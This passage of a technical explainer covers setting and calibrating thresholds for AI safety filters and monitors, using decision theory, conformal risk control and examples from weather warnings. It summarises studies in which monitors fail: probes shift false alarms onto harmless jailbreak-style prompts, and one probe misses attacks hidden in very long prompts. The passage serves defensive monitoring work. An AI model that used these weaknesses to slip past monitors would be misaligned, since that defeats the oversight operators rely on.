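Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, but treating a whole sample of it as harmless can make the upper threshold too high. That threshold depends only on the highest scores in the sample, and harmful requests have high scores. Labelling the sample would identify these requests, but it is expensive when the sample is large.

In the million-request example, 161 requests reach the upper threshold, which the operator set for a false positive rate of 0.01%. If the operator instead sets it to capture the top 0.01% of all traffic, only 100 requests can reach it, so the threshold rises to about 3.9.

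| | Threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% of harmless requests | 3.72 | 61 | 100 | 61% |
| Top 0.01% of all requests | about 3.9 | 54 | 46 | 54% |

The actual false positive rate is less than half the 0.01% that the operator believes it to be, and the alarm misses seven more harmful requests a day. In effect, the operator has set an alert budget without meaning to. The predictive value of an alarm rises from 38% to 54%, so the mistake may look like an improvement to the people who review alarms.

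Contamination barely changes the lower threshold. The top 0.5% of all traffic is 5,000 requests, of which only 92 are harmful, so the threshold moves from 2.576 to about 2.582. Contamination matters when the share of harmful items is close to or above the target false positive rate. It therefore affects strict thresholds most, and these also need the largest samples, which operators are least able to label in full.

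To set the upper threshold, the operator only needs to label the highest-scoring requests, because the others don't affect it. In the example, a reviewer could read the top 161 requests, discard the 61 harmful ones and set the threshold from the remaining 100. The reviewer has to judge those requests correctly, though, and high-scoring harmless requests are often the hardest to judge.

Labels can be wrong or inconsistent even in a carefully built dataset. Kim and colleagues counted every day without a damage report as free of bleaching, but researchers at South Korea's fisheries institute told them that farms with early discolouration often recover after timely fertilising, and that these cases never enter the official statistics. Some of the 92 false alerts may therefore have been correct, and Kim and colleagues describe their false positive rate of 3.5% as an upper bound. In an earlier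 study at Beidler and colleagues' department, staff who rated the severity of the same reports reached only "fair agreement".

### Which harmless items to sample

A false positive rate is an average over a particular mix of harmless items. In the seaweed data, all 92 false alerts came from the 1,568 harmless records from 2024, a rate of 5.9%. The 1,048 harmless records from 2025, which cover only January to May, produced none. The overall rate of 3.5% therefore depends on how many records from a quiet season the sample includes.

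For AI filters, the difference between kinds of harmless request can be much larger. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors that read a language model's activations, testing across 15 open models whether they catch more harmful prompts than the model already refuses. Any monitor can catch more by flagging more, so they set each threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about one in twenty.

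Their harmless prompts were of two difficult kinds. Of these prompts, 236 were ordinary instructions that contained one or two violent or criminal-sounding words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The other 300 were innocent requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training. One was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, presented as part of a fictitious system upgrade.

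The table gives the results for a linear probe, a simple monitor trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. The differences are medians over the 15 models, in percentage points of harmful prompts caught.

| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Probe compared with the model's refusals |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 2 points fewer |
| Alarming words only | 47 points more |
| Jailbreak style only | 8 points fewer |

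All three rows show the same probe, which looks excellent in the middle row. Its training data included many harmless requests that sounded alarming, so it had presumably learned to give them low scores. A threshold based on those scores is also low, so many harmful prompts exceed it. But many harmless jailbreak-style prompts exceed it too. At this threshold, the probe flagged 59% of them, whereas the models refused only 4%. Mishra and colleagues say that such monitors move false alarms from one kind of prompt to another.

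Even a small share of harmless requests resembling the jailbreak-style prompts could overwhelm reviewers. If they made up 1% of the harmless requests in the million-request example, and a filter flagged 59% of them, they alone would produce about 5,900 false alerts a day, more than the 5,000 the operator had planned for in total.

Mishra and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on harmless data that is hard to classify. Every monitor they tried separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on ordinary test data, so an easy sample would not have revealed the problem. Their exact percentages are less certain than the pattern because, with both kinds of prompt combined, each threshold depended on only about 24 flagged prompts, which implies a relative error of about 20%. Language models also wrote and checked the alarming prompts, with no manual review.

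A threshold set only on hard cases will be too high if most real traffic is easier, and the filter will miss harmful requests that a lower threshold would catch. When De Negri and colleagues applied their 5% thresholds to programming and medical prompts, which they had kept out of the validation data, their probes raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of healthy responses. An operator who wants to predict the number of alerts needs a sample that resembles real traffic. To find out which users the false alerts will affect, the operator also needs a separate false positive rate for each difficult group.

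### Requiring several flags in a row

Some monitors score the same thing repeatedly, such as a response at each token or a farm each day. Their operators can wait for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm. A single high score on a harmless item then doesn't trigger an alarm, so the threshold can be lower without increasing the false positive rate.

De Negri and colleagues tested this by requiring 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens. Each time they set the threshold again so that 5% of healthy validation responses raised an alarm. These are the results for the probe on Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral:

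| Flags required in a row | Share of looping text flagged | Typical first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 108 tokens after the loop starts |
| 16 | 89% | 110 tokens after |
| 64 | 96% | 114 tokens after |

The lower threshold flags far more of the loop, but the alarm comes no earlier. Flagging starts sooner, but the alarm has to wait until the run is complete, and here the two effects roughly cancel. On the other two models, longer runs also flagged more text without triggering the first alarm any earlier. The rule therefore helps an operator see how much of a response is affected, but does little to help them stop it early.

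The seaweed service uses a similar rule for a different purpose. It raises a farm's grade only after several consecutive days above a threshold, and lowers it only after several clear days. This should keep farms from switching grades every time their score changes slightly, which could otherwise happen easily because the alert band is only 0.018 wide.

The rule suits repetition loops unusually well because, in this study, they continue until the response reaches its length limit. An alarm that waits for 64 flagged tokens can still come thousands of tokens before the end. A harmful instruction may be only a sentence or two long, so a monitor that needs 64 flagged tokens could miss it entirely. For harmful content, an operator would have to base the run length on the shortest passage the alarm must catch, then measure recall again.

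## Setting thresholds from the costs of errors

An operator can set a threshold from a target false positive rate, but still needs a reason to choose a target of 0.5% rather than 5%. Decision theory bases this choice on costs. The operator estimates the expected cost of each action at a given probability of harm and chooses the action with the lowest. The thresholds are the probabilities at which the lowest-cost action changes.

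### Allow, review or block

Suppose a filter allows silent items, sends warnings to a human reviewer and blocks alarms. Its score is calibrated, so an item with score p has probability p of being harmful. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of blocking a harmless item and R the cost of a review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | p × M |
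| Review | R |
| Block | (1 − p) × F |

An input that is harmful with probability p has an expected cost of pM if it is allowed and (1 − p)F if it is blocked, where M is the cost of missing a harmful input and F is the cost of blocking a harmless one. If review costs R, it has a lower expected cost than allowing when p > R/M, and a lower expected cost than blocking when p < 1 − R/F. The lower threshold is therefore R/M and the upper threshold is 1 − R/F.

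If a miss costs 1,000, a wrongful block 20 and a review 2, the filter should send an item to a reviewer when the probability that it is harmful is between 0.2% and 90%. For example, an item with a 2% chance of being harmful has an expected cost of 20 if allowed, 19.60 if blocked and 2 if reviewed.

The review band disappears once R reaches MF/(M + F), because R/M is then at least 1 − R/F. In the example, this limit is 19.6, just under the cost of a wrongful block. If a review costs more than this, the operator should use a binary alarm and block everything above p = F/(M + F), which is about 0.02 in the example.

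The lower threshold doesn't depend on F. The upper threshold doesn't depend on M, so two people who disagree about how bad a miss is can still agree on when to block without review, provided they both trust the reviewers.

In the million-request example, probabilities of 0.002 and 0.9 correspond to scores of about 2.75 and 4.85. The filter would send about 3,050 requests a day to reviewers and block about 20, nearly all of them harmful. About 11 harmful requests would pass without being flagged. The rule assumes that reviewers can handle any number of requests and that R is the same for each. If their time is short, R must also include the value of what they would otherwise have read.

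### The reject option

Computer scientists call this choice the reject option, because the classifier "rejects" an item when it declines to decide. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and how the system's error rate depends on the share of items it rejects. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates the rule for the case where an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The classifier rejects an item if its most likely class has a probability of at most 1 − c. With two classes, it rejects when p is between c and 1 − c, as in the three-action rule with M = F = 1 and R = c.

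Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that c should be below 0.5, because random guessing costs 0.5 on average. The formula MF/(M + F) gives the same limit when both errors cost 1.

Misses and wrongful blocks rarely have the same cost in a safety filter. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a version of the rule for any table of costs. The classifier finds the final decision with the lowest expected cost, and rejects the item if rejection has an even lower one.

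*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) shows that, for two classes with unequal costs, the total cost splits into one part that depends only on the lower threshold and another that depends only on the upper. An operator can therefore set each threshold separately. Tortorella tested the rule on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes, using the records of 768 women and seven sets of costs.

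In four of the seven sets, there was no band. Tortorella had also assigned a benefit to correct decisions. Rejecting a case loses that benefit, and in those four sets the penalties for errors were too small to justify the loss. The band appeared when the penalties were larger. In the most extreme set, where the penalty for missing a case of diabetes was 32 times the penalty for a rejection, the network rejected 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without. Rejecting cases gave a better overall result than deciding every case, but someone else had to diagnose most of the women.

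### Reviewers who miss harmful items

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they miss a share m of the harmful items they read, the expected cost of a review rises from R to R + m × p × M. Repeating the two comparisons gives new thresholds:

lower threshold = R / (M × (1 − m))

upper threshold = (F − R) / (F + m × M)

The table applies these formulas to the same costs as before.

| Harmful items that reviewers miss | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
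|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0020 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.0021 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.0022 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.0040 | 0.03 |

The lower threshold hardly moves, because a reviewer who misses one harmful item in ten is still far better than no reviewer. The upper threshold falls steeply, to 0.15, because blocking has a lower expected cost than review at any probability above that. At p = 0.9, for example, sending an item to this reviewer adds an expected cost of 90 from misses, whereas blocking it costs only 2.

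For the million-request service, a 10% miss rate among reviewers moves the upper threshold from a score of 4.85 to about 3.87.

| With reviewers who miss 10% | Old thresholds | New thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 3,050 | 2,730 |
| Harmful requests blocked automatically | 20 | 55 |
| Harmless requests blocked automatically | 1 | 55 |
| Harmful requests that reviewers miss | 7 | 3 |
| Total cost a day | about 23,600 | about 21,000 |

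Half of the automatic blocks are now wrong, but the total cost is lower because the extra wrongful blocks add about 1,100 a day, while fewer misses by reviewers save about 3,600.

Reviewers can also block harmless items by mistake, which mainly affects the lower threshold. If they wrongly block 5% of the harmless items they read, in addition to missing 10% of the harmful ones, the lower threshold rises from 0.0022 to 0.0033 and the upper one falls from 0.15 to 0.14. Nearly all items near the lower threshold are harmless, so these mistakes add about 1 to the cost of each review there.

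These formulas assume that reviewers miss the same share of harmful items at every score. Reviewers may well miss a smaller share of high-scoring items, if whatever raised the score is also obvious to a person. In that case the upper threshold should be higher than the formula gives. An operator can measure how the share missed varies by giving reviewers known harmful items with a range of scores.

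When reviewers are imperfect, the upper threshold also depends on M, the cost of a miss. If reviewers miss 10% of harmful cases, raising M from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the upper threshold from 0.15 to below 0.02. People who disagree about the cost of a miss will then also disagree about when to block.

### Different thresholds for different severities

Some harms are much worse than others, so a single value of M cannot cover them all. Weather forecasters have the same problem when they issue warnings for both minor and catastrophic floods. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose a framework that gives each level of severity its own probability threshold.

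For each severity, the forecaster either warns or doesn't, so the threshold is F/(M + F), the same as for a filter without reviewers. The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%.

Taggart and Wilke illustrate this with an imaginary town on a river, whose residents have said how they would compare misses with false alarms.

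| River height | Consequence | Miss compared with false alarm | Threshold | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 m | Causeway floods, causing detours | Equally bad | 50% | Yellow |
| Above 4 m | Low-lying areas flood and the school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | Orange |
| Above 6 m | Levee breaks, isolating a third of the town | 4 times as bad | 20% | Red |

The forecaster issues the highest warning whose threshold the forecast meets. The cost ratio of 4 gives a red threshold of 20%, which the scoring also uses. One sentence in the paper has 25%, but this appears to be a slip.

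The severities overlap on purpose, so "above 3 m" includes every higher flood. Taggart and Wilke illustrate the problem with separate categories using a rainfall service that issues a yellow warning when the chance of moderate rain is at least 10%. Suppose the forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. If the categories are separate, none reaches its threshold and the service issues no warning, despite a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. An AI filter that splits one kind of harm into separate grades could fail in the same way.

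Under the three-action rule, the thresholds fall as the harm becomes more severe. If reviewers miss 10%, the band runs from 0.0022 to 0.15 for a harm that costs 1,000, and from about 0.00002 to 0.002 for one that costs 100,000. At the higher cost, the filter would block requests with only a 0.2% chance of being harmful, which may be acceptable for a small category of requests but would be intolerable across a whole service.

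### Scoring the warnings

The framework also scores forecasters after the event, and lower scores are better. A false alarm scores the threshold and a miss scores one minus the threshold, so at the red level a false alarm scores 0.2 and a miss 0.8. Correct decisions score 0. If the probability of a flood above 6 m is p, the expected score is 0.2 × (1 − p) for warning and 0.8 × p for not warning. These are equal at p = 20%, so forecasters get the best expected score by warning exactly when p exceeds the threshold.

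The town then multiplies each level's score by a weight that reflects how much is at stake: 1 for yellow, 3 for orange and 10 for red. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a flood above 3 m, 30% above 4 m and 10% above 6 m, and therefore issues an orange warning. If the river peaks at 3.5 m, the orange warning was a false alarm and scores 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. If the river reaches 6.5 m, the forecaster missed a red-level flood and scores 0.8 × 10 = 8. The weights don't change the thresholds, but they show forecasters where accuracy matters most.

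Taggart and Wilke tested the scoring on a million simulated forecasts of extreme heat. The correct thresholds were 10%, 30% and 50%, and all weights were equal.

| Simulated forecaster | Thresholds used | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Good information | Correct | 0.0333 |
| Good information | Too low (5%, 20%, 40%) | 0.0350 |
| Good information | Too high (20%, 40%, 60%) | 0.0352 |
| Poorer information | Correct | 0.0984 |

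Using the wrong thresholds made the score 5% to 6% worse, while poorer information nearly tripled it. The simulated forecasters knew the exact probabilities their information supported, but the operator of a real classifier does not.

### When scores are not probabilities

The three-action rule requires calibrated scores, but calibration is hard to check near a low threshold, where it matters most. If the lower threshold is 0.002 and scores are calibrated, only about one in 500 items scored near it is harmful. An operator would have to label about 5,000 of these items to find ten harmful ones, and the estimated rate of harm would still have a relative error of about 30%.

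Hendrickx and colleagues advise against Chow's rule when the probabilities are only estimates. They recommend Tortorella's method, which uses the ROC curve, a graph of recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. An operator can measure this curve on labelled data without knowing what probability each score represents. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that errors in the estimated probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, and that a separate rejection threshold for each class gives better results.

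Tortorella's results suggest how large the difference can be. The table compares the thresholds he found for the diabetes network with those the same costs would give for calibrated probabilities.

| Cost of a missed case | Tortorella's thresholds | Thresholds for calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.30 and 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.10 and 0.70 | 0.17 and 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.09 and 0.75 |

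In the first row, the two bands don't overlap. Poor calibration is one likely reason, and chance is another, because Tortorella measured the curve on only about 77 patients.

### Minimising the cost on held-out cases

A more direct method is to try many thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to software that watches business processes, such as loan applications, and raises an alarm when a case seems likely to end badly, so that staff can intervene.

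Their cost model has four parts: the cost of intervening, the cost of a bad outcome, the extra cost of intervening when nothing was wrong, and the share of the damage that an intervention prevents. A bank that suspects card fraud, for example, pays to send a new card and may lose a customer whose card it blocked needlessly. An alarm is worthwhile only if the damage it prevents costs more than the intervention. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful items, the review counts as an intervention that prevents 90% of the damage.

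The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the classifier on one set of past cases.
2. Calculate the total cost of each candidate threshold on a second set, and keep the cheapest.
3. Measure the cost on a third set of later cases.

Teinemaa and colleagues tested this on two sets of records from a Dutch lender, one of Italian traffic fines and one of unemployment benefits. They varied the cost of a bad outcome from 1 to 20 times the cost of an intervention. Never raising an alarm cost least when the two costs were equal, and always raising one cost least when a bad outcome cost far more. At ratios in between, the chosen threshold cost less than both policies and a fixed threshold of 0.5, except for traffic fines at a ratio of 2, where never raising an alarm cost slightly less.

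The method needs scores that rank cases reasonably well, but they don't have to be calibrated. Teinemaa and colleagues tried a standard calibration technique but left it out because it often made the probabilities less accurate. The exact threshold sometimes made no difference. For one of the lender's datasets, at a ratio of 5, every threshold from 0 to 0.4 gave the same cost.

An operator could use the same procedure for a three-level alarm by searching for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost. However, harmful items are so rare that a sample of 100,000 requests from the million-request service would contain only about ten. With a miss costing 1,000 and a review 2, a single harmful request just below the lower threshold would add as much to the total as 500 reviews, so the result would depend on the scores of a few requests. The operator could add harmful examples from elsewhere,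 but would have to reduce their weight to match the true base rate. Otherwise misses would dominate the total and the lower threshold would be set too low.

Teinemaa and colleagues assumed that every alarm leads to an intervention and ignored staff workload. They tested the method only on past records and left open whether the people who run a process can state its costs naturally and simply.

### Disputed costs

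For an AI filter, the cost of a review is fairly easy to estimate from wages and reading time. The harm from a miss is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the user does with the answer and whether they could have found it elsewhere. Reasonable people's estimates of that harm could differ by a factor of ten or more.

The next table shows what happens to the million-request service if a miss really costs 1,000 but the operator assumes a different cost. Reviewers are always right in this example, so the upper threshold stays at 0.9.

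| Assumed cost of a miss | Lower threshold | Reviews a day | Misses a day | True cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 490 | 25 | 26,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 3,050 | 11 | 16,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 15,000 | 3 | 33,300 |

An estimate ten times too high doubles the total cost, and one ten times too low raises it by more than half. Smaller errors matter much less. If the operator assumes 2,000, the cost rises by only about 7%. The estimate therefore only needs to be within a factor of two or three, though even that may be impossible to guarantee for rare and serious harms.

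The costs also fall on different people. The operator pays for reviews, a wrongful block harms a user, and the victim of a miss may never have used the service. If an operator counted only the damage to its own reputation and valued a miss at 50, the lower threshold would rise from 0.002 to 0.04.

*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) proposes choosing the weather warning with the lowest expected loss, using a separate table of losses for each kind of user. An earlier draft, *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, compares a householder's losses with a forecaster's for rain in Devon, England. Both lose 100 if heavy rain comes without a warning. If a red warning is followed by very little rain, the householder loses 40 for needless preparations and the forecaster loses 70, mostly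 from embarrassment.

The two tables turn the same forecasts into different warnings. The householder's table produces red warnings for the three highest forecast categories, while the forecaster's never produces one. Heavy rain arrives with only a yellow warning or none 25% of the time under the forecaster's table and 3% of the time under the householder's. The researchers made up both tables as illustrations, so the exact figures matter less than the general point that an agency's fear of embarrassment can change public warnings.

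In their draft, they call estimating the losses the most difficult and most important part of the method. They suggest that people could enter their own losses online and receive warnings tailored to them. This could work for rain warnings, because the householder bears the losses from both kinds of error, but not for an AI filter whose misses harm people other than the user.

### The costs that a threshold implies

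Every threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody has put a number on it. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021), which Taggart and Wilke build on, explains that warning whenever the probability exceeds t is optimal only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated score therefore implies that the two errors are equally bad.

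In a draft paper, Economou and colleagues ask the same question about a tool that the UK's national weather service, the Met Office, used to suggest warnings to its forecasters. The tool suggested red only when the chance of the most severe weather exceeded 60%. That threshold implies a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, meaning that failing to raise an amber warning to red before such weather is only two-thirds as bad as raising it unnecessarily. The Met Office might defend that ratio if red warnings are very disruptive, but it had not stated any losses that would support it.

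The two thresholds in the original million-request example came from target false positive rates, not error costs. A request at the lower threshold has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so if reviewers are always right, the operator is treating one miss as equal to 1,000 reviews, which seems plausible. At the upper threshold the chance is about 9%, which implies that wrongly blocking a legitimate user is only 1.1 times as bad as a review. Most operators would consider it worse than that.

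But if reviewers miss 10% of harmful items, the same pair of thresholds implies that a wrongful block costs about 12 times as much as a review. The operator has to measure how often the reviewers are wrong before judging whether the upper threshold is too low.

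## Keeping error rates stable on new traffic

A threshold that meets its target error rate on a validation sample can still miss it in use. The sample may have been unrepresentative by chance, or the traffic may have changed since the operator collected the sample. Errors can also go unnoticed, because nobody labels the items that pass without an alarm.

### A margin for chance

An operator who picks the lowest threshold that meets a target on one sample fits the threshold to that sample, so on average it does slightly worse on new traffic. If 50 of 1,000 harmless items in the sample reach the threshold, the false positive rate on new traffic averages 5.1%, not 5%.

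Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct for this with a simple rule. The operator chooses a threshold for which

(n × observed risk + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

Here n is the number of items in the sample, the observed risk is their average loss, and B is the largest loss a single item can cause. For false positives, the loss is 1 if a harmless item raises an alert and 0 otherwise, so the observed risk is the false positive rate and B is 1. With 1,000 items and a target of 5%, the observed rate must be at most 4.9%, so at most 49 items may reach the threshold instead of 50.

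Adding B amounts to assuming that the next, unseen item will have the largest possible loss. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) refines the rule because this assumption is often too pessimistic at cautious thresholds.

The correction is small for a target false positive rate of 5% but large for stricter targets. At 0.01%, the operator needs at least 9,999 harmless items, even if none of them reaches the threshold. With fewer, the rule allows only a threshold so high that nothing raises an alarm.

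The guarantee is an average over both new items and the samples the operator might have collected, so it doesn't cover the particular threshold the operator ends up with. When 49 of 1,000 sampled items reach the threshold, the true false positive rate is between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of samples, and it exceeds 5% for nearly half.

An operator who wants more assurance can require 95% confidence that the true rate is within the target. An exact calculation then allows only 38 false alerts among the 1,000 items. Cruder formulas require much wider margins. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a margin that works for any score distribution, but it is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 items. Shrinking it to 0.01 points would take about 180 million items.

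Conformal risk control makes two main assumptions. The first is that the sample and the new items are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any of the probabilities. This assumption fails if traffic changes. The second is that moving the threshold in the cautious direction never increases the loss on any item. False positives meet this condition, since raising a threshold cannot add alerts. The total loss from all errors doesn't, since a higher threshold means fewer reviews but more misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

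### Why two thresholds need two bounds

The rule sets one threshold to limit one kind of error, so the operator has to apply it separately to the lower and upper thresholds. Keeping the false positive rate at the lower threshold below 0.5% also keeps the rate at the upper threshold below 0.5%, but that limit is 50 times the 0.01% target in the million-request example. If each threshold meets its target with 95% confidence, the operator can be at least 90% confident that both do.

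The two bounds can also limit different errors. An operator could set the lower threshold from harmful items, so that at most 5% are missed, and the upper threshold from harmless items, so that at most 0.01% raise an alarm. In the million-request example, no single threshold meets both limits. A three-level alarm with thresholds at about 2.36 and 3.72 can meet them, but it produces about 9,200 false warnings a day.

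A limit on the number of warnings is harder to guarantee because it depends on both thresholds, and the original rule handles only one adjustable number. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the rule to several, with a guarantee that depends on how much the risk changes when one item is added to or removed from the sample. This may be a problem for a strict upper threshold, because a single high-scoring item can move it a long way.

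### Stopping a response midway

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used conformal risk control to calibrate a monitor that can interrupt a language model while it is still writing. After each step (a token, a line of reasoning or a turn of conversation), a second model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

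Schirmer and colleagues counted false alarms and misses over whole sequences, because one low estimate anywhere in a sequence is enough to raise an alarm. The operator chooses which of the two rates to limit. The researchers set the threshold both by conformal risk control and by the stricter method that uses a confidence bound.

They tested the monitor on three datasets:

- **MATH** consists of mathematics problems, and a wrong solution counts as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B-Instruct 26%. The verifier was a model that specialises in checking mathematical reasoning.
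- **Anthropic Red Teaming** contains conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a language model. The verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier.
- **FineHarm** contains single exchanges, and its verifier had learned from the dataset's own training examples to detect harm token by token.

The comparison method, e-valuator, uses a sequential test, which considers the whole history of scores rather than one score at a time. It calculates how many times more likely that history is for unsafe outputs than for safe ones, and raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. For a 5% false alarm limit, the strict version requires a ratio of 20. E-valuator needs a separate trained classifier for every step, whereas the simpler monitor needs only a threshold.

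Both versions of the simple monitor kept false alarms within their limits. The strict version of e-valuator exceeded false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, perhaps because it has to estimate the ratio from limited data. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results for a 20% limit. The last two columns give the average share of the sequence completed before a correct alarm.

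| Data | Caught by simple monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Alarm point, simple monitor | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On the red-teaming conversations, the simple monitor was much faster than e-valuator but caught far fewer sequences. Each method's alarm points include only the sequences it caught, so e-valuator may have been slower partly because it caught harder cases that take longer to recognise.

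Calibration controlled false alarms on every dataset, but recall depended on the verifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's confidence in the words it generated, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm limit near 30%. They also tried limiting missed detections on MATH, and the limit held, but a strict limit led to frequent false alarms.

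The strictest false alarm limit listed in the paper is 5%, which is 500 times the target for the upper threshold in the million-request example. The monitor was calibrated and tested on the same kind of data, so the results don't show how well it would work if traffic changed. It also uses the same threshold at every step, even though a verifier's scores may depend on how far along the response is.

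### When the traffic changes

Suppose the scores of harmless requests in the million-request example rise by 0.3 standard deviations, perhaps because a new group of users sends slightly different requests. False alarms rise from about 100 to 314 a day, and false warnings from about 4,900 to 11,100. The predictive value of an alarm drops from 38% to 16%.

New traffic can raise the false positive rate by more than chance would explain. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's false positive rate there ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Because the thresholds were set on only 200 instructions,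 chance alone could have explained a rate of up to about 9%.

When the researchers reset the thresholds on real users' prompts, false positives returned to roughly 5%, but recall fell. These are their results for a linear probe, with recall averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak:

| Language model | False positive rate, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
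| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The high recall at the old threshold came partly from flagging far more harmless prompts than intended. Averages can also hide abrupt changes. For one detector on Llama-2, recall on one kind of jailbreak jumped from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Those prompts all had similar scores, so a small change in the threshold could take the detector from catching very few of them to catching nearly all.

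A change in traffic can also overload reviewers even if the number of harmful requests stays the same. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a filter that refers uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, with a threshold set so that the filter would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On three new benchmarks, a version trained without a step to make its confidence match its accuracy decided only 34% to 42%, so it referred about three times as many cases as planned. A version trained with that step, and with its threshold set the same way, decided substantially more cases itself.

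The scores of harmful prompts can change too. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones. A linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. It averages over every token, so a brief harmful request hardly affects the score of a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A more flexible attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. It raised no false alerts on long harmless prompts, so an operator who tracked only false alerts would not have noticed the missed attacks.

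### Monitoring each level

Operators can detect some of these changes by tracking the number of alerts and their predictive value separately for warnings and alarms. The table shows how three changes would affect the million-request service.

| | Alarms a day | True alarms | Warnings a day | True warnings | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 161 | 61 (38%) | 4,931 | 31 (0.6%) | 8 |
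| Harmless scores rise by 0.3 | 375 | 61 (16%) | 11,100 | 31 (0.3%) | 8 |
| Harmful requests double | 222 | 122 (55%) | 4,960 | 62 (1.3%) | 15 |
| Harmful scores fall by 0.3 | 149 | 49 (33%) | 4,940 | 38 (0.8%) | 13 |

A rise in the scores of harmless requests is obvious within a day, because the number of alarms normally varies by only about 13 either way. It also lowers the alarms' predictive value, whereas a doubling of harmful requests produces more alarms and raises their predictive value. The operator therefore needs both the alarm count and the predictive value to tell whether extra alarms are false or come from an attack.

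The last row is the most worrying because misses increase by more than half while the number of alerts barely changes. True alarms fall from 61 to 49, but true warnings rise from 31 to 38. If there had simply been fewer harmful requests that day, both would have fallen. If true alerts keep moving from alarms to warnings, the scores of harmful requests are probably falling, and some of those requests will be slipping below the lower threshold. The operator would need several days of reviewed alerts to be sure.

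Reviews take time, so some monitors look only at scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than a set amount. In 87% of 800 test runs, the monitor detected the change and raised no false alarm on an unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 items on average.

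These were easy cases, since the traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with mixed traffic, the changed items had to make up 20% of the stream before the monitor detected them 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over a longer period could detect changed items when they made up 4% of the stream, after about 930 items. Harmful requests are only 0.01% of the million-request service's traffic, so even a large change in their scores would hardly affect the overall distribution.

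The monitor itself can raise false alarms. When Leong gave it a mixture of harmless chat, code and creative writing, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The monitor's reference sample, like the classifier's calibration sample, therefore has to include the normal variety of traffic.

### When to reset the thresholds

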